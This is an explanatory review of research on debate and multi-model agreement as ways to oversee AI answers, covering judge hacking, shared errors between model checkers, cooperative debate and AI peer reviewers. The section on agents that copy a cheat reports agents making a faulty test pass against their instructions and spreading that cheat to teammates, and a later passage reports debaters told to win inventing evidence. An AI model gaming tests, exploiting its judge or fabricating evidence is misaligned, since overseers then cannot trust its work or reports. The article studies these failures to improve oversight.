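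The group imitated training by favouring the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* items at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If *N* items have ranks from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the item with rank *k* wins with probability

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Raising *n* for the solutions or the critiques shows the effect of selecting more strongly for winning on either side.

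On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, a clear case of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on the programming problems, on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, or on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

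On the programs and puzzles, debate worked better than giving the proposer a longer thinking budget, so the benefit didn't come only from using more tokens. The longer thinking budget worked better on the Lean proofs.

A stronger critique can change the judge's verdict. In one case, an incorrect program used a formula to predict how many random steps it takes to visit every point in a network. For a network made up of a central point and its two neighbours, starting at the centre, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and reported no error, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. A stronger critique claimed that the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

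The correct answer is 5, made up of one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the second. The winning critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong number. Its specific counterexample persuaded the judge despite the arithmetic error, and the same kind of error could lead a judge to reject a correct program.

Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with that of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without a critic. A difference in method could explain this. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. Over many training steps, however, a generator can learn tricks that work on every question, including tricks that get past a particular fixed critic. A critic trained alongside the generator can adapt to these tricks.

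The selection experiment was also small, with 28 questions in the main tests. In some of these tests, adding an ordinary critic brought accuracy close to its ceiling, which left little room for a better critic to improve it. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Arcadia Alignment considers the value of optimising the critic unsettled. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest critique, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

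### When the judge learns too

All of these experiments kept the judge fixed while the debaters tried to win. An experiment with images, also from 2026, tested what happens when the judge can adapt. It divided each picture into 36 cells and showed only four to the judge, a small neural network. In consultancy, an agent named what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The agents were search programs, not trained models, and they found the best choices against the judge.

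The first judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then received no further training. As the consultant's search grew stronger, the judge named the right class less often, because the consultant found unusual sets of cells that misled it. Across six sets of images, the judge's accuracy was 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points lower than with a consultant that picked cells at random. With debate, accuracy stayed roughly steady, and at full search strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than with consultancy.

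Debate's advantage largely disappeared when the judge trained on the evidence that each method produced. On handwritten digits, the agent named the right class 94.4% of the time with consultancy and 93.4–94.1% in two-turn debates, depending on the scoring rule. Four-turn debates did worse, at 88–89%. The judge had learned when to trust the agent's claim, so there was little exploitation left for an opponent to prevent.

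Even with the frozen judge, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging that judge's verdicts over random sets of cells. The opponent therefore seems to have helped mainly by stopping the agent from exploiting the judge, rather than by helping the judge understand more. That fits Kenton and colleagues' results, where the judge's stability improved more than the model's peak accuracy.

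These agents showed the judge cells of a picture, which is much simpler than arguing about a proof, and they couldn't explain anything, so debate may have more to offer on tasks where arguments matter. Training the judge also required the correct label for every picture. Developers lack such labels on the tasks for which they most need a judge, so a frozen or only partly trained judge is more realistic there.

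## Does debate help with verification or only with answer quality?

Debate can help a supervisor check an answer when it produces specific objections the supervisor can test. Agreement among agents that have already talked to one another is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Sceptics argue that multi-agent debate changes the agents' answers but does not make them easier to verify. The agents share blind spots, so some mistakes survive the discussion. They also nearly always end up agreeing, so an outsider sees the same consensus whether they are right or wrong. Supporters argue that objections turn a vague doubt into a claim someone can check, and that disagreement shows a busy supervisor where to look.

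### What two checkers miss together

The value of agreement depends on how often two checkers make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this by having pairs of models judge the same fixed claims without any discussion. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then the share that both accept is

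*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%, so each model catches 80% of the other's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, both accept 8%, and each catches only 60% of the other's errors. In the worst case the researchers found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

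Choosing checkers from different model families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In tests that read the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family.

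A supervisor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, but if both accept only the false one, the supervisor can't distinguish their error from a correct answer. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers.

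Independent agreement can still be good evidence on an easier task. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether an answer matched a reference answer, and two people checked 400 of the cases. The models' majority verdict was right 99.1% of the time when they were unanimous and 94.8% when they split. About 15 of the roughly 16 errors were in split cases, but the models split on 72% of cases, so a supervisor who reviewed only those would still have had a lot to read.

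Agreement between models was less informative when the task required more interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for students in mathematics tutoring sessions. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

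The checker also has to be good enough for its disagreement to be evidence of an error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scored each answer by how low a probability a second model assigned to it. This score usually helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but it did worse than chance for one pair of models with nearly equal ability. The study did not test a checker weaker than the model it was checking, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

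### Agreement after discussion

Discussion makes agents' errors more alike, but it doesn't always make their agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared independent answers with several forms of communication, using agents drawn from four models with five prompting styles. For agents built on different models, debate raised the correlation between their results from about 0.35 to 0.47.

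On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 25.6% of the agents that had been right on their own were wrong after a debate, while only 11.1% of those that had been wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 3.2 points, because only about a fifth of the agents had been right before the debate.

The researchers then tested whether the share of agents supporting the winning answer is a good measure of confidence. If 60% of agents support the winning answer on a set of questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time, the calibration error is 20 points. The table gives the average error over five benchmarks.

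| Arrangement | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|
| Debate, every agent reads every other | 14.6 |
| Tree, answers pass upwards in pairs | 14.8 |
| Hub, one agent reads all the others | 17.6 |
| Independent answers | 18.0 |
| Chain, each agent reads all earlier ones | 19.5 |

Debate did slightly better than independent voting, probably because independent agents give different wrong answers. The winning answer then has modest support even when it is right, and discussion leads more agents to adopt it. But the errors varied by about 8 points between benchmarks, so debate's 3.4-point advantage is weak evidence.

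An average also doesn't show the direction of the error. A supervisor wastes time checking a right answer that has too little support, and may accept a wrong answer that has too much. Huang and colleagues found that support tended to be too low on grade-school mathematics and trivia and too high on TruthfulQA. A supervisor who knows only that 90% of the agents agree can't tell whether that support is too low or too high.

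Information about the agents helps more. A program that also learned which agents tend to fail together ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 73% for vote share alone. But training it required questions with known answers.

### AI reviewers that read each other's reviews

A December 2026 study found that discussion can produce agreement without improving judgments. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different developers review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. All eight reviews combined missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

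In another experiment, nine models read the reviews of a paper and decided whether to accept it. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison is biased towards the human reviews, since the conferences presumably relied on them to make their decisions. Conferences can also be wrong about a paper, so the models may have been right in some of these cases.

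AI reviewers may be more useful for the objections they raise than for their ratings. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found that different AI reviewers had similar detection rates but caught visibly different errors. Averaging their ratings would lose much of the information about which errors each reviewer caught. A supervisor could keep that information by collecting every objection, but would also have to check the false objections.

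### Cooperating to settle a disagreement

Jiang and colleagues tested whether cooperation could replace the opposition in judged debate. In their July 2026 study, two strong models act as consultants to a weaker judge:

1. The consultants answer a question separately. The experiment uses only questions on which exactly one of them is right.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
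3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or reach five turns.
5. The judge reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

On 620 expert-level questions, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate, in which the consultants had to defend their opening answers. Judges scored 57.0% with two consultants that never interacted.

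Cooperation's advantage over debate disappeared as judges became stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself.

The gain for weak judges came from better answers, with almost no checking by the judge. The consultants agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy scores imply that more than 200 of the 607 joint answers were wrong, and it rejected at most two of those. Taking the better consultant's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a supervisor may not know which consultant is better.

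Cooperation tended to move the consultants towards the truth. In a follow-up, the researchers balanced the questions so that each consultant started out right about half the time. Cooperation averaged about 59% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from always trusting one consultant. But on the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judge to the right answer only about 35% of the time. The researchers call a false consensus an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on the system.

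### Cooperating to find errors

Chen and colleagues provide a better test of cooperation as verification, because the answers under review never changed. Their debaters looked for mistakes in responses that GPT-4 had already written. In ten runs with each of four pairings, cooperative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points on the F2 score for error detection.

Cooperative debate beat a single model by much less than it beat competitive debate. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, two models of similar ability, it scored 2.1 or 2.6 points higher than the better model alone, depending on which model also served as judge. Pairing GPT-4o mini with a weaker Mistral model lowered its score from 81.0 to 79.4. Much of the large gap between cooperative and competitive debate is therefore due to competitive debate's poor results. When debaters were told to win, they invented evidence and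 made overconfident claims.

Each model answered some questions correctly that the other got wrong. Someone who always knew which model to believe would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task. Cooperative debate achieved only a small part of that reduction.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperation is at least as good as competition, but the result depends mostly on its assumptions. They compare the worst stable outcome of competition, in which the messages carry no information, with the best stable outcome of cooperation. They also assume that cooperating debaters aim to inform the judge. A supervisor can't assume this, and judged debate is meant for cases where debaters may not have that aim.

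### Debate among model judges

The judges themselves can also debate. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had several model judges give verdicts, read one another's responses and revise. The debate ends when all the judges agree. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, a majority vote decides. The table gives percentage scores for this method and for an ordinary majority vote on two tests in which judges choose the better of two responses.

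| Model | JudgeBench, vote | JudgeBench, debate | LLMBar, vote | LLMBar, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 59.7 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 81.8 |

Debate did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences are within the reported margins of error. On BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning questions, the same method lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. These results hint that discussion helps more when models compare existing answers than when they produce their own. Even then, the supervisor still has to decide whether to trust the panel's verdict.

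Hu and colleagues also proposed a rule for when to stop the debate. After each round, a program counts how many judges are right on each question and fits a mixture of two distributions to those counts. The mixture can describe a panel that is mostly right on some questions and mostly wrong on others. The program then measures the largest gap between the mixture's cumulative curve and the previous round's. The debate ends when this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

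As described, the rule works only when the correct verdicts are already known. A supervisor could therefore use it to set the number of rounds from practice questions, but not to decide when a new dispute is settled. A panel may also stop changing its verdict because its members have converged on the same mistake.

The researchers prove that debate beats the opening vote, assuming that once the judges interpret the task in the same way, their responses are independent. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold if the judges copy one another or share strong biases.

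### Agents that copy a cheat

The agents discussed so far mostly made honest mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could knowingly break a rule. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular test inputs and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

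When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also copied the cheat, though less often in some cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times.

In one experiment, catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. Another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

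Treating teammates as independent overseers is risky because an agent that reads its peers' work may learn a forbidden shortcut from it. If several agents pass the same test, they may all be using that shortcut, and a supervisor who counts them as separate confirmations will be misled.

The experiments don't rule out using a model to oversee its peers. The agents that copied were trying to complete the task, and nobody had asked them to check others' work. When the same model acted as reviewer, it rejected almost every cheat. The main results don't include how often it also rejected honest code, so they can't establish how good a reviewer it was. The agents also weren't debating, and Vaid did not test whether they would conspire to deceive a supervisor.

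Objections from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 (15%) after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A supervisor should therefore collect objections before announcing a verdict, and keep reviewers separate from the agents whose work they check.

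### A test that separates the two benefits

To find out whether debate improves verification, an experiment has to stop it from changing the answers. It could run as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers whose correctness the researchers know but the supervisor does not.
2. Let agents debate each answer, but keep the original answer as the one under review.
3. Assign supervisors at random to see the answer alone, the answer with independent critiques, or the answer with the debate. Give each group the same amount of time.
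4. Ask them to accept or reject the original answer, and record separately how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject.

Debate has helped with verification if supervisors who read it accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Comparing these supervisors with the group that reads independent critiques shows whether the discussion adds anything to the critiques. Researchers can measure answer quality by scoring the agents' revised answers without a supervisor.

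Such an experiment needs many wrong answers. Suppose supervisors accept half of the wrong answers without help and 40% after reading a debate. Each group would have to judge about 200 wrong answers for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Some studies already use part of this design. Elasky and colleagues held the proposed answer fixed while a critic and the proposer argued about it, and found that judges accepted fewer wrong answers in three of five pairings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares ways of selecting an answer from the same fixed pool, so no method can gain by generating better candidates.

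The cooperative experiment by Jiang and colleagues would need only a small change to test verification. The judge could read the whole discussion and then say whether the first consultant's opening answer was correct, regardless of what the two consultants later agreed on. A judge that adopts their consensus would look accurate whenever the consensus is right, so the researchers should separately report how often the judge errs when the consensus is wrong.
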